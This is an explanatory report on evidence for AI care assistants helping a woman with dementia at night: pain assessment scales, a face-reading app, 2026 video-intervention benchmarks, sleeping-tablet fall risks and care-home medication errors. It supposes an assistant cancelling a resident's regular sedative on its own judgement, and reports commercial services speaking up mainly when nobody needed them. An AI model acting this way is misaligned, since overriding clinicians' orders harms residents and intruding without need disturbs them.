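The main measure was a nurses' questionnaire on 29 agitated behaviours, with scores from 29 to 203. After eight weeks the treatment group scored 7 points better than the control group (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 10.3), a 17% advantage. When the treatment stopped, agitation worsened again over the next four weeks. Husebo and colleagues compare the 17% advantage with those in three trials of risperidone, an antipsychotic often used for agitation, which were 3%, 13% and 18% over placebo.

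The control group received no placebo, although the people rating agitation did not know which units had the protocol. Opioids may also have calmed some residents by making them drowsy. Husebo and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the result, since only about a quarter took sedating drugs and the treatment group did not get worse at everyday activities or on a test of cognition. Claud Regnard, a palliative care doctor, objected in a letter to the *BMJ* that pain is not the only cause of distress in dementia. According to Bonifer's *Schmerztherapie bei Demenz*, Regnard thinks pain medicine should come at the end of the search for a cause, partly because opioids carry risks such as constipation.

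The trial is good evidence that pain causes a fair amount of agitation, but weaker support for giving the woman a tablet when she paces. Staff offered the medicines at breakfast, lunch and dinner whatever the resident was doing, and only 59% of the treatment group had clinically relevant pain scores at the start. If the assistant notices that she has been up and limping on four nights out of seven, it would stay closest to what Husebo and colleagues tested by telling the staff, so that her prescriber can consider regular doses. With regular doses, nobody would have to guess as often at night whether she is in pain.

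### Scoring pain by watching

Staff need to assess each resident individually, because an average effect across 60 units can't establish whether a particular resident is in pain. When residents can't report pain reliably, staff can use an observation scale such as Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia (PAINAD), one of the most common. An observer watches the resident for a few minutes and gives 0, 1 or 2 points each for breathing, distressed sounds, facial expression, body language and how easily the resident can be consoled, for a total of 0 to 10. *Which score most likely represents pain on the observational PAINAD pain scale* (2012) recommends treating a total of 2 or more as probable pain and a reason to try pain treatment, and a total of 1 as a reason to stay attentive.

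The scale includes pacing. In the version published by Interior Health, a Canadian health authority, "distressed pacing" scores one point for body language, a frightened face scores another, and being able to be reassured by voice or touch scores a third. A woman who has woken from a nightmare and paces until a carer speaks to her could therefore score 3 without being in pain. The form classes scores of 1 to 3 as mild pain and suggests comfort measures, such as repositioning or distraction, or a mild painkiller such as paracetamol.

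Warden, Hurley and Volicer (2003) introduced the PAINAD scale in *Development and psychometric evaluation of the Pain Assessment in Advanced Dementia* and found that scores differed significantly before and after pain medicine. They had tested the scale on a relatively small number of men and asked for more research before anyone recommended it universally. A later systematic review, *Psychometric properties of pain measurements for people living with dementia*, found that different observers usually give similar PAINAD scores, with agreement of 0.79 to 0.94 where 1 is perfect, but judged the overall evidence for the scale to be limited.

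Observers can agree with each other and still measure something other than pain. In *Probable Pain on the Pain Assessment in Impaired Cognition (PAIC15) Instrument* (2021), van der Steen, Westzaan and colleagues studied 238 Dutch nursing-home residents with dementia. Doctors in training, or staff they had instructed, scored each resident on PAINAD and on a newer 15-item scale, PAIC15, and then asked the resident about pain. Scores on the two scales correlated at 0.72, which is unsurprising because they share several items. The correlation between PAIC15 and the residents' own answers was only 0.09.

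People with dementia may forget or deny pain, so their answers are not fully reliable either. But 83% of these residents could say whether they were in pain, even though about a third of the sample had severe dementia. An assistant that sees signs of pain and offers a tablet without asking first would miss the best evidence available for most of the people it looks after. For the minority who can't answer, it has only the signs, and a carer should judge those.

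### Software that reads the face

PainChek, an app first known as ePAT, automates part of this assessment. A carer points a phone or tablet at the person's face for three seconds while software looks for nine facial movements associated with pain, such as tightened eyelids or a wrinkled nose. The carer then answers 33 items about voice, movement, behaviour, activity and the body. Each item counts for one point, and a total of 7 or more out of 42 means pain. The automated part can contribute at most nine points, so PainChek in this form can help a carer assess pain, but a hallway camera running it could not replace her.

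The best accuracy figures come from Hoti, Atee and Hughes (2018), in *Clinimetric properties of the electronic Pain Assessment Tool (ePAT) for aged-care residents*. In 400 paired assessments of 34 residents in two Australian homes, the app identified 96.1% of the episodes that nurses had classed as pain and classed 91.4% of the others as free of pain. The paper was peer-reviewed, but the company that sells the app sponsored the research, and all three authors held shares in it. The nurses used the Abbey Pain Scale, which also relies on observation, so the figures measure agreement between two observational tools. The team chose residents with known painful conditions and assessed them between one and four in the afternoon.

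A university team obtained less favourable results for the PainChek app in two London hospitals. Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, compared it with PAINAD in 63 patients with dementia. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.53 at rest and 0.79 after movement. At rest, PAINAD indicated pain in 40% of patients and PainChek in 14% of assessments. After movement, the figures were 51% and 33%. Sampson and colleagues conclude that PainChek is valid and reliable, and the correlations partly support this, but staff deciding whom to treat would have identified very different numbers of people with the two tools.

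Pain was easier to measure after movement. At night, an assistant therefore gets better evidence about the woman's hip from watching her get out of bed and take her first steps than from watching her lie still.

### What a flag is worth

Even a fairly good detector can be wrong more often than it is right, because most of the woman's wakings may have nothing to do with pain. Suppose that pain causes 20% of them. Suppose too that the assistant's detector flags 80% of the painful wakings and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. These numbers are invented for illustration. In 100 wakings, this is what would happen:

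| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Another cause | 24 | 56 | 80 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 100 |

The detector raises 40 flags, and pain is the cause of 16 of them. A flag therefore means pain 40% of the time:

P(pain | flag) = (0.20 × 0.80) / (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.80 × 0.30) = 0.16 / 0.40 = 0.40

The flag doubles the probability that she is in pain from 20% to 40%, and without a flag it falls to about 7%. So the detector is informative, but an assistant that treated every flag as pain would be wrong in three cases out of five. Whether 40% is enough to justify speaking to her, or mentioning paracetamol, depends on the harm each mistake would do.

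The result also depends heavily on how often pain causes her wakings. If pain caused half of them, the same detector's flags would be right 73% of the time, and if it caused one in twenty, only 12%. Published accuracy therefore doesn't transfer easily between settings. When the PainChek app indicated pain in Hoti and colleagues' study, the nurses' scale did too 97% of the time, but that scale indicated pain in 77% of all the assessments. If pain were present in only 20% of wakings, the same sensitivity and specificity would make the app right about 74% of the time when it indicated pain.

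Asking her can improve the estimate more than watching for longer. Suppose she answers yes to "Does your hip hurt?" on 70% of the nights when it does and on 10% of the nights when it doesn't. The 16 flagged wakings with pain would produce about 11 yeses, and the 24 without it about two. After a flag, a yes would therefore raise the probability of pain to 82%, and a no would lower it to 18%. This works only because her answer is new evidence. If the motion sensor raises a second flag ten minutes later because she is still pacing, that flag adds very little evidence, and a program that counted the two flags as independent would greatly overestimate the probability of pain.

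Automated insulin delivery can dose without a request because it measures the need continuously and a doctor has already prescribed the response. The next readings also show whether a dose worked. If the woman goes back to bed after taking paracetamol, the assistant won't know whether the tablet helped or she was just tired.

### Judging from video when to step in

A camera gives a care assistant more information than a motion sensor does, and in 2026 several research teams tested how well AI models judge from live video when someone needs help. *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes ProAgent, a system in which a small, fast model decides several times a second whether to respond or stay silent, and a larger model decides what to say or do. The team trained the fast model on 224,268 sequences from 20,258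 videos, including stretches when it should stay silent.

They then ran 60 cases with a robot called Reachy Mini, 20 each on guiding people during an activity, warning them about errors or risks, and responding to their needs. The systems were told their general responsibilities but not what would happen. The table gives the average timing error and a completion score from 0 to 1 for the cases about people's needs, which are the closest to care.

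| System | Timing error | Completion score |
|---|---|---|
| ProAgent | 1.98 seconds | 0.849 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.06 seconds | 0.676 |
| Gemini 3 | 9.15 seconds | 0.640 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 10.09 seconds | 0.189 |

ProAgent also scored highest on guidance and warnings. These results suggest that training can teach a model when to step in, and that strong general models don't necessarily do this well or quickly. But every case included a moment when the robot ought to act, so the scores give little indication of how often the robot would bother someone who was fine.

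A separate test on recorded video gives some idea of that. When ProAgent was given only a standing role, such as helping a cook, it produced 0.18 responses a minute that matched no moment the annotators had marked as calling for one. That was far fewer than most rival systems, but at that rate a device would make about 86 such responses in an eight-hour night. The real number would probably be lower, because much less happens in a dark bedroom than in a kitchen, and some of the unmatched responses may have been useful. ProAgent's F1 score, which combines catching the right moments with avoiding false alarms, was 33% in this condition and 42% when it was told what to look out for.

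Yang and colleagues also filmed a person sitting down and holding their lower leg while the robot came over and stayed nearby. They suggest that a sustained sign like this may justify checking in, after which the person can explain what help they want. They do not treat the inference as authority to do more: "Permission to act remains distinct from an inferred need."

Commercial voice-and-video services did much worse in a test from the robot maker AGIBOT. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them by playing recorded scenes and noting whether they spoke unprompted.

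| Service | Spoke when someone needed help | Spoke when there was a risk | Spoke when nothing was needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Omni | 25% | 31% | 50% |
| Doubao | 19% | 24% | 22% |
| Gemini Live | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| GPT Realtime | 29% | 49% | 66% |
| MOSS | 34% | 20% | 42% |

All five services spoke more often when nothing was needed than when someone needed help. If GPT Realtime behaved this way in the woman's hallway, and she needed help on 20% of the nights she was up, only about one in ten of its interruptions would be justified, compared with one in five for an assistant that spoke at random. The test is not quite fair to the services, because the scenes of people needing help were real recordings from robots at work and the scenes where nothing was needed were AI-generated, so the services may have been reacting to differences in the footage.

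Asking the services directly did not solve the problem. When a voice at the end of each scene asked whether to intervene, the services averaged 2.16 to 2.74 out of 3 where the right answer was no, but only 0.49 to 1.43 where someone needed help. A system that leaned towards saying no would produce a similar pattern. The test scenes came from public service settings such as shops and reception desks, so these figures are not error rates for care. They are still a good reason not to trust a general-purpose service at the bedside to decide when to speak.

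### When carers choose not to intervene

Both tests count silence after a real need as a failure, but carers sometimes notice a problem and deliberately leave it alone. Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026), in *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, interviewed 14 people who care for or work with people with dementia, including four family carers, three professional carers and two specialist nurses. They asked about disorientation (confusion about time, place or who people are). Eleven of the 14 named confusion about time as the most common form, and eight said it was a particular problem at night, when fewer staff are on duty and the family is absent.

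The carers recognised disorientation from patterns, such as being awake at night, waiting for meals at odd hours or asking the same question repeatedly, and seldom from a single mistake. They often decided not to correct the person. One explained that people "get a bit angry with you because that's not their reality", and another had seen correction overwhelm residents and lead to difficult behaviour. A family carer said that telling her relative the time had worked well earlier in the illness but no longer did. The right response for one person can therefore change over the years, so an assistant that had learned it would have to keep checking whether it still worked.

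Ten participants wanted the robot to call a carer when there was a safety risk or when it was unsure what was happening. One described how a person could get from bed to the front door without anyone stopping them. Twelve were open to a robot that helped in a supportive way, and one suggested the robot could tell the person that it is dark outside and not yet time to get up.

That gentle sentence would suit the woman in the hallway if she had mistaken the hour, but if her hip hurt, she would go back to bed in pain. A mental health practitioner thought it would be much better all round if a robot could get someone back to bed without disturbing the carer. This is a reasonable hope for a tired family but a poor measure of success, because the sensor readings would be the same whether the woman had been comforted or had given up and lain down in pain. Asking about her hip before mentioning the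 time would take a few seconds and give her a chance to say it hurts.

The study is small, and Akinrintoyo and Salomons interviewed no one with dementia, so it can't establish how people feel when others leave them alone. It does show a problem with training an assistant on what staff do. If a carer sees the woman pacing, judges that she is content and walks on, the records may look the same as if nobody had noticed her. Unless staff note that they chose to wait, and why, a model trained on those records cannot distinguish good judgement from a missed need.

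## Weighing the harm of a sleeping tablet in old age

If the woman in the hallway is up only because she can't sleep, the second medicine in her care plan is meant for nights like this. Whether the tablet would do her more good than harm depends on how much sleep it adds and how often it leads to a fall, a fracture or confusion the next morning. Most studies follow people who take tablets for weeks, but a care assistant has to judge a single dose.

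### How a sleeping tablet leads to a fall

The sleeping tablets that matter most here are benzodiazepines, such as temazepam, lorazepam and diazepam, and the newer Z-drugs, such as zolpidem and zopiclone. Both strengthen the effect of GABA, a chemical that quietens nerve cells, in the parts of the brain that control balance as well as those that control sleep. *Zolpidem Use and the Risk of Injury* lists drowsiness, dizziness and poorer control of posture among zolpidem's effects. Benzodiazepines also relax muscles and slow reactions, according to *Association Between Sleep-Related Medication Use and Recurrent Falls Among Inpatients*, so a woman who stumbles after taking one is less able to catch herself.

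Older people are more sensitive to benzodiazepines and break down long-acting ones such as diazepam more slowly, according to *American Geriatrics Society 2023 updated AGS Beers Criteria®* (2023), an expert panel's list of medicines that older people should usually avoid. If someone takes diazepam several nights in a row, it can build up and affect her during the day.

The time of the dose matters more with a short-acting drug. Zolpidem peaks in the blood about 1.6 hours after a dose, and the level then halves roughly every 2.5 hours, according to *Is Zolpidem Associated with Increased Risk of Fractures in the Elderly*. If the woman took it at 23:00, the level would peak at about 00:35 and fall to a quarter of the peak by about 05:35. If she took it at 03:00, half the peak level would remain just after 07:00, when she might be getting up for breakfast. These times would be later in someone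 who clears the drug slowly.

A sleeping tablet won't stop her needing the toilet either. If she wakes at half past four to go, she has to find her slippers and cross a dark room while the drug is near its peak. Some people who take zolpidem also sleepwalk. A motion sensor would record either event as more pacing, and an assistant could easily conclude that the first tablet hadn't worked.

Norwegian data fit this account. *Risk of hip fracture among older people using anxiolytic and hypnotic drugs* followed everyone in Norway born before 1945 from 2005 to 2010. People taking Z-drugs broke 30% more hips than expected at night (95% confidence interval 20% to 40%) and 10% more than expected during the day (10% to 20%). But people who sleep badly also spend more of the night on their feet, so the drug may not explain all of the difference.

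### What the Beers Criteria advise

The panel gives the same advice on all three groups of medicines that older people commonly take for sleep.

| Medicines | Advice | Quality of evidence | Strength of recommendation | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benzodiazepines | Avoid | Moderate | Strong | Delirium, falls, fractures, car crashes and dependence |
| Z-drugs | Avoid | Moderate | Strong | Similar harms, and very little extra sleep |
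| Sedating antihistamines, such as diphenhydramine | Avoid | Moderate | Strong | Confusion and constipation; they stop working for sleep as the body adapts |

A strong recommendation means that the panel thinks the harms clearly outweigh the benefits. Moderate evidence means that further research will probably affect the panel's confidence in its estimate of the drug's effects and may change that estimate. The panel accepts benzodiazepines for some purposes, including seizures, alcohol withdrawal and severe generalised anxiety, but not for insomnia. It also warns that taking a benzodiazepine with an opioid can cause profound sedation, slowed breathing and death. A resident who wears an opioid patch for her hip would therefore face a danger that might not appear in the instructions for her sleeping tablet.

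Many countries sell sedating antihistamines without a prescription, so the woman's daughter might bring some in as a mild alternative. Nothing in the list indicates that they are mild, and an assistant should not suggest them.

The panel had 12 members from medicine, nursing and pharmacy. Its searches covered June 2017 to May 2022 and returned 33,965 references, and the panel entered 451 papers into evidence tables. Members then voted anonymously on each entry. If three or more were unsure or disagreed, the panel discussed the entry again. The public could also comment on the draft.

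The criteria apply to people aged 65 and over, except in hospice and end-of-life care. The panel calls them "a blunt instrument" that can't describe every exception, and says they should support, not replace, shared decisions between clinician and patient. If the woman's doctor has considered the risks and still ordered the tablet, an assistant has no authority to overrule that order, but the entry is a good reason for the assistant not to bring up the tablet.

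Software that checks prescriptions against the list should match drug classes, because the panel intends its class headings to cover every drug in a class unless it specifies otherwise. The list names the Z-drugs available in the United States: eszopiclone, zaleplon and zolpidem. A search for those exact names would miss zopiclone, which 95% of the patients on a Z-drug were taking in a British cohort study, *Adverse effects of Z-drugs for sleep disturbance in people living with dementia*.

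The American Geriatrics Society is scheduled to update the Beers Criteria every three years (Firebaugh, 2026, *Medications-Beers Criteria*), which made the next version due in 2026. PharMerica, a pharmacy company, also expected it that year in *Marking 35 Years of the Beers Criteria*. But the last two updates, in 2019 and 2023, each came after four years, and the society's *News/Press Releases* (2026) had announced neither a new version nor a draft by late November. For the previous update, the society invited comments on a draft in November 2022 (American Geriatrics Society, 2022) and published the final text the following May. At that pace, even a draft released in December 2026 would not become final until well into 2027, so the 2023 version is the one to use.

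In July 2025 the society added a companion list of safer treatments. The American Geriatrics Society's *AGS Releases New Beers Criteria® Alternatives List to Support Safer Prescribing* (2025) says the list covers both other medicines and treatments without medicine. For insomnia, the best-established treatment without medicine is a form of cognitive behavioural therapy that changes people's sleep habits and the worries that keep them awake. It takes weeks, so it may reduce the number of bad nights but can't help tonight. Among medicines, the 2023 panel judged the antidepressant doxepin about as safe as placebo at doses of up to 6 mg a day, but advises against higher doses. The prescriber must decide on any such switch. The assistant can help by recording how often the woman is awake and what has helped, such as a drink or some company.

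### How much sleep the tablet adds

*Sedative hypnotics in older people with insomnia* (Glass, Lanctôt and colleagues, 2005) provides the best estimate of the benefit. It pooled 24 randomised trials with 2,417 participants aged 60 or over. Compared with placebo, a sedative added about 25 minutes of sleep and prevented about 0.6 wakings a night.

Compared with placebo, a sedative would improve sleep for about eight more people in every 100 (one in 13) and cause side effects in about 17 more (one in six). Cognitive problems such as confusion or memory loss were 4.8 times as common as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 15.5), and daytime fatigue was 3.8 times as common (1.9 to 7.8). Most side effects were mild and passed. Some people would gladly accept a groggy morning for a better night's sleep, so these figures alone don't settle whether a particular person should take a sedative.

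Hospital trials are less encouraging. *What do hypnotics cost hospitals and healthcare?*, an article critical of these drugs, describes a systematic review of 15 controlled hospital trials that found insufficient evidence that medicines improve patients' sleep. Five of the trials showed some evidence that benzodiazepine tablets helped patients fall asleep sooner, but most of the treated patients still took more than 30 minutes.

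The same article cites a 1982 study of 331 patient charts at a teaching hospital. Doctors there prescribed a hypnotic on admission for 96% of surgical patients and 46% of medical patients without recording a reason and without the patient's request or knowledge.

A prescription is therefore weak evidence that anybody needs the tablet, and an assistant should not infer from it that the woman sleeps badly.

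### Falls among people who take hypnotics

Trials of a few weeks record too few falls to measure the risk well, so most of the evidence comes from medical records. In *Falls, healthcare resources and costs in older adults with insomnia*, which used American insurance data, people treated for insomnia had 9.2 falls per 100 person-years, compared with 4.1 for people without a sleep disorder. This comparison can't separate the effect of the drugs from that of insomnia, because the people who didn't take the drugs didn't have insomnia either.

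*Zolpidem is independently associated with increased risk of inpatient falls* (Kolla, Lovely and colleagues, 2013) is closer to the assistant's problem. It compared hospital patients who were prescribed zolpidem and received it with those who were prescribed it but never received it. Of the patients who received it, 3.04% fell, against 0.71% of the others, a difference of about 2.3 patients per 100. After adjustment for age, illness, delirium, insomnia and other differences, the odds of a fall were still 4.4 times as high among those who received it (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.8).

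A ratio that large is probably not due to the drug alone. Patients who took the tablet were presumably sleeping worse than those who didn't, and adjusting for a diagnosis of insomnia only partly corrects for this, because many sleepless patients are never diagnosed. Pain, breathlessness or early delirium can keep a patient awake, lead a nurse to give zolpidem, and also make a fall more likely.

*Association between hypnotic medication use and in-hospital falls among older adults*, a newer study, used hazard ratios to compare how fast falls accumulated in patients on hypnotics and patients on none. The adjusted ratio was 1.42 (1.24 to 1.64) for benzodiazepines and Z-drugs, and 1.46 (1.25 to 1.70) for a newer group of drugs, which act on the brain's wakefulness and body-clock signals rather than on GABA. Both kinds of drug may cause falls equally often, but it is at least as likely that the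 patients taking them shared something else, such as being awake and unwell. Either way, the result doesn't support treating the newer drugs as a safe replacement.

### The tablet or the sleepless night

The strongest challenge to blaming the tablets came from Michigan nursing homes, where Avidan, Fries and colleagues (2005) followed 34,163 residents for five to seven months in *Insomnia and hypnotic use, recorded in the minimum data set*. Hypnotic use did not clearly predict falls once they had adjusted for insomnia and other differences (odds ratio 1.13, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.30), but insomnia did (1.52, 1.38 to 1.66). Compared with residents who slept well, the odds of falling were 55% higher for those with untreated insomnia and 32% higher for those who still had insomnia despite taking a hypnotic.

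If that pattern is causal, leaving the woman awake is also dangerous, and a tablet that worked might protect her. But staff may have avoided giving hypnotics to the residents who were least steady, which would make the drugs look safer than they are. The researchers also recorded hypnotic use during only one week and then counted falls over months, during which some residents would have stopped or started taking the drugs.

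*Insomnia, Benzodiazepine Use, and Falls among Residents in Long-term Care Facilities* found a different pattern among 605 residents in Shanghai, of whom 22% fell within a year. Residents without insomnia who took no hypnotic fell least. Those with insomnia who took no hypnotic fell more often than good sleepers who took one, which agrees with the Michigan finding. But residents with insomnia who also took benzodiazepines fell most of all, so there was no sign that the tablets protected them.

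The useful comparison for the woman in the hallway is with someone who sleeps as badly but takes no sedative. The British study of people with dementia made that comparison, and also the more usual one, with people who had recently seen their doctor and took no sedative. The table gives hazard ratios for Z-drug users, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Event | Compared with non-users who had recently seen a doctor | Compared with people who slept badly and took no sedative |
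|---|---|---|
| Fall | 1.43 (1.26 to 1.62) | 1.02 (0.87 to 1.21) |
| Any fracture | 1.34 (1.08 to 1.67) | 1.32 (0.99 to 1.75) |
| Hip fracture | 1.59 (1.15 to 2.19) | 1.38 (0.92 to 2.06) |

In the fairer comparison, the excess of falls disappeared but most of the excess of fractures remained, although the confidence intervals include no effect. Sedated people may fall about as often but land harder because they react too slowly to break the fall, or the difference may be due to chance. Most of these patients took a low dose of zopiclone. Only 17% had instructions to take their tablets when required, so the study mainly describes regular use.

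*How Do You Know Which Health Care Effectiveness Research You Can Trust?* describes how benzodiazepine use dropped drastically after New York restricted the drugs, yet hip fractures did not decline compared with neighbouring New Jersey. This is evidence against a large effect on hip fractures, but there could still be a modest one, because doctors could have turned to other sedatives and most hip fractures happen to people who take no benzodiazepine.

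### Comparing people with themselves

A case-crossover study tries to remove the differences between people by comparing each person with herself. Researchers take people who have all had a fracture and check whether each one was taking the drug just before it and during an earlier period. Someone who took it in both periods, or in neither, tells them nothing about the risk. With one earlier period per person, the odds ratio is simple:

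odds ratio = people exposed only just before the fracture / people exposed only in the earlier period

If 100 people took the drug just before the fracture but not in the earlier period, and 60 did the opposite, the odds ratio would be 100 / 60, or about 1.7. Age, sex, frailty and lifelong poor sleep can't explain the difference if they were the same in both periods.

Berry, Lee and colleagues (2013) applied this design to 15,528 long-stay nursing-home residents with a hip fracture in *Nonbenzodiazepine sleep medication use and hip fractures in nursing home residents*. Pharmacies had dispensed a Z-drug to 1,715 of them before the fracture. The odds of a fracture were 1.66 times as high during periods of use (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 1.90), and 2.20 times as high among new users (1.76 to 2.74). A Korean study of zolpidem and fractures with 1,508 participants found a similar figure of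 1.72 (1.37 to 2.16).

These results answer the objection fairly well for long-standing insomnia, but not for insomnia that has just begun. A resident might develop a chest infection, sleep badly, receive her first Z-drug and fall because the infection has made her weak. Her earlier self is then a poor comparison, and the high figure for new users could partly reflect whatever led to the prescription. This problem is especially likely with when-required tablets, because people take them on their worst nights.

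The design partly suits the assistant's question because people who take a tablet every night drop out of the calculation, so the estimate comes from those who start, stop or take it occasionally. But dispensing records show only when a pharmacy supplied the tablets, not whether a resident took one on the night she fell.

Pooling more studies hasn't resolved the matter. *Benzodiazepines, Z-drugs and the risk of hip fracture* (Donnelly, Bracchi and colleagues, 2017) combined observational studies, so its pooled figure includes any confounding in those studies. *Risks Associated With Benzodiazepine Long‐Term Use in Chronic Insomnia*, a more specialised meta-analysis, had only two studies of falls. One had 120 participants, the other had groups of 25 to 28, and the two defined insomnia differently.

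The tablets probably do cause some falls. In placebo-controlled trials, they caused confusion and fatigue, which insomnia can't explain because both groups had it. *Reducing hypnotic use in insomnia management among Australian veterans* also reports that people's balance improved in some trials of stopping hypnotics. But poor sleep and illness account for a good part of the raw association between the tablets and falls, so a designer who used the fourfold figure from the hospital study would overstate the harm.

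A sleeping tablet is riskier for someone who is already unsteady. In *Balance dysfunction the most significant cause of in-hospital falls*, 211 of 2,860 inpatients fell, and a simple balance test separated fallers from non-fallers better than hypnotic use did. How steadily the woman walks tonight may therefore be a better guide to her risk of falling than which tablet she takes. If she has already fallen while taking a sleeping tablet, the prescriber should review it before anyone offers her another.

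### Withholding a regular dose

Missing a dose can also be dangerous for someone who takes a benzodiazepine every night. Her brain has adapted to the drug, and if she stops suddenly she may become anxious, shaky and unable to sleep. In severe cases she may have seizures, and the US Food and Drug Administration warned in 2020 that withdrawal reactions can be life-threatening. The Beers panel recognises the danger too, as it accepts benzodiazepines as a treatment for benzodiazepine withdrawal.

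An assistant that had learned only that sleeping tablets cause falls might cancel a woman's regular dose because she looked unsteady. Several nights without the tablet could leave her agitated and unable to sleep, which the assistant would then interpret as new needs. It should tell a carer that she is unsteady and leave the decision about the dose to a clinician. A person who is hard to rouse or breathing slowly needs urgent help, and nobody should give them a sedative while they wait for it.

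The prescription label doesn't reliably show whether someone is dependent on a sleeping tablet. If the administration record shows that a woman took her when-required tablet on 28 of the last 30 nights, she may be dependent on it. The assistant should check the pattern of use before treating a missed tablet as harmless, and also when a 14-day order in an American nursing home is about to run out. It can't offer a tablet without a valid order, but it can alert the prescriber several days before the last tablet.

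Stopping gradually is often possible. The Australian article describes a review of programmes for people aged 65 and over in which between 27% and 80% of participants stopped, although follow-up lasted a year at most. *Brief intervention for inappropriate z-hypnotics use in older adults* describes a trial in which 45% of patients reduced their use after a letter or a consultation with their doctor, against 15% of a control group. In *3 Common Drugs Older Adults Might Be Overusing* (Span, 2026), Michael Steinman, a geriatrician who co-chairs the Beers panel, compared medicines to barnacles: "They're easy to start, but they can be hard to stop." The difficulty of stopping is a further drawback of the first few tablets, and estimates of harm per dose usually omit it.

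### An estimate for one dose

No study has measured how many falls follow a single when-required tablet in a care home. A rough estimate requires knowing how often the person falls without the tablet and how much the tablet multiplies that rate on the day she takes it.

extra falls per dose = (usual falls per year / 365) × (rate ratio − 1)

The table applies this to two residents. The first falls once every four years, which is roughly the rate the Shanghai study implies if the risk is constant through the year. The second is frailer, with an assumed rate of 1.5 falls a year. The ratios are 1.0, from the British comparison with other poor sleepers; 1.4, from the hospital study of older patients; and 1.7, from the case-crossover studies, which measured fractures rather than falls.

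| Rate ratio | Extra falls per 10,000 doses, steadier resident | Extra falls per 10,000 doses, frailer resident |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 3 | 16 |
| 1.7 | 5 | 29 |

A defensible range is therefore from no extra falls to about one for every 340 doses. Hip fractures are much rarer. If we also assume that 3% of residents break a hip each year, ratios of 1.4 to 1.7 would mean one extra hip fracture for every 17,000 to 30,000 doses.

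A reasonable upper figure for the benefit is 25 minutes of extra sleep. At a ratio of 1.4, the frailer resident would gain about 250 hours of sleep for each extra fall, and the steadier one about 1,500. Whether the sleep is worth the risk depends on how much a resident wants it and how badly a fall would injure her, neither of which is reported in these studies.

The weakest assumption is that a ratio measured over weeks of treatment applies to a single day on which she takes one tablet. If people in the studies took their tablets on only half the days, the extra risk on each of those days would be about twice what the ratio suggests. A first-ever dose may also be riskier than later ones. The estimate also depends on her receiving only one dose of the right drug, with no alcohol or opioid.

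The benefit is no more certain. In the trials people took a tablet at bedtime, and nobody knows whether one taken at three in the morning adds 25 minutes of sleep or only shifts that sleep to after breakfast. The most common harm, drowsiness or confusion in the morning, is also hard to estimate for a single dose. The drug caused side effects in about 17% of trial participants, but that figure covers a whole course of treatment. One tablet would probably cause fewer in similar people, but a woman with dementia could be much more susceptible.

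All of this applies to a woman who wants to sleep and can't. If she is awake and content, the tablet has no benefit to outweigh even the smallest of these risks.

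## Counting how often medicines go wrong in care homes

The estimate of falls per sleeping tablet assumed that the woman in the hallway gets one dose of the right drug, but this doesn't always happen in care homes. A doctor can prescribe the wrong medicine, a pharmacy can dispense a prescription incorrectly, and a carer can give a medicine incorrectly. Some drugs also require monitoring, such as blood tests, which may not get done. These errors leave different evidence, so researchers have to look for them in different places.

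*Care homes' use of medicines study* (Barber, Alldred and colleagues, 2009) checked all four stages for 256 residents of 55 UK homes. On average, the residents were 85 years old and took eight medicines. In the table, an opportunity is one act that could go wrong, such as prescribing one medicine or giving one dose.

| Stage | How the researchers checked | Errors per opportunity | Residents affected | Mean harm score |
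|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | A pharmacist reviewed the notes and consulted the resident or staff | 8.3% | 39.1% | 2.6 |
| Dispensing | They compared the supplied medicines with the prescription and administration record | 9.8% | 36.7% | 2.0 |
| Administration | They watched two medicines rounds for each resident | 8.4% | 22.3% | 2.1 |
| Monitoring | The pharmacist's review also covered the tests each drug required | 14.7% | 10.5% | 3.7 |

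Altogether, 178 residents (69.5%) had at least one error, and the average was 1.9 errors each. Many of these errors were in paperwork. Missing information, such as the strength of a tablet, made up 38% of the prescribing errors, and most dispensing errors were on labels. The pharmacy had supplied the wrong contents in only 2.3% of items.

Researchers sometimes misquote the 69.5% from the 2009 study, usually abbreviated as CHUMS. Holland, Bond and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of effectiveness and safety of pharmacist independent prescribers in care homes*, write that 70% of residents experienced errors "daily". CHUMS combined one review of each resident's prescriptions, one check of the packs and two medicines rounds, so it did not measure how many residents experienced errors each day. A faulty prescription could have been in place for months.

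The harm scores are expert judgements of what each error could do, and nobody followed the residents to see what happened. A family doctor, an old-age psychiatrist, a clinical pharmacologist and two pharmacists each rated every error from 0 (no harm) to 10 (death), and the researchers averaged the five ratings. The highest average was 6.6. Pharmacists also stepped in whenever an error seemed likely to hurt someone. Barber and colleagues did see several errors, mostly in monitoring, that had caused harm or probably would.

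Counts of actual harm vary widely. *Relationship between medication safety‐related processes and medication use* cites rates of medication-related harm from 1.89 to 36.4 per 100 residents per month, and *Development of a High‐Risk Medication List for Australian Residential Aged Care* cites a median of three adverse events per resident per year. These figures can include side effects of correctly given doses. Lomas (2016), in *Impact of medication errors ‘surprisingly low’ in nursing home residents*, reports that Australian researchers consider errors common but seldom serious in their impact. The low average scores in CHUMS are consistent with this, but they do not show that a second sedative or a tablet meant for somebody else is harmless.

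### Missed doses and interrupted rounds

Of the 116 administration errors in CHUMS, 57 (49.1%) were omissions and 25 (21.6%) were wrong doses. The most common reason for an omission was that the home did not have the medicine, and staff found it particularly hard to order the right quantity of when-required medicines. A reminder from a care assistant might prevent a missed dose, but only if the medicine is in stock. The assistant should therefore check the stock before it offers the woman paracetamol, or it may fully wake her at three in the morning to offer a medicine the home doesn't have.

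Some omissions are deliberate. *Medication administration in aged care facilities* describes a study in which 58% of omitted doses resulted from a clinical decision. If a carer held back a sedative because a resident was already drowsy, an assistant that treated the omitted dose as an error would be pressing her to reverse a good decision.

The CHUMS team also conducted 89 interviews with care staff, doctors and pharmacists about causes. Their answers covered much more than carelessness:

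- **Doctors** often did not know the resident and lacked information when they prescribed. Homes dealt with 3.8 general practices on average, and one home dealt with 14.
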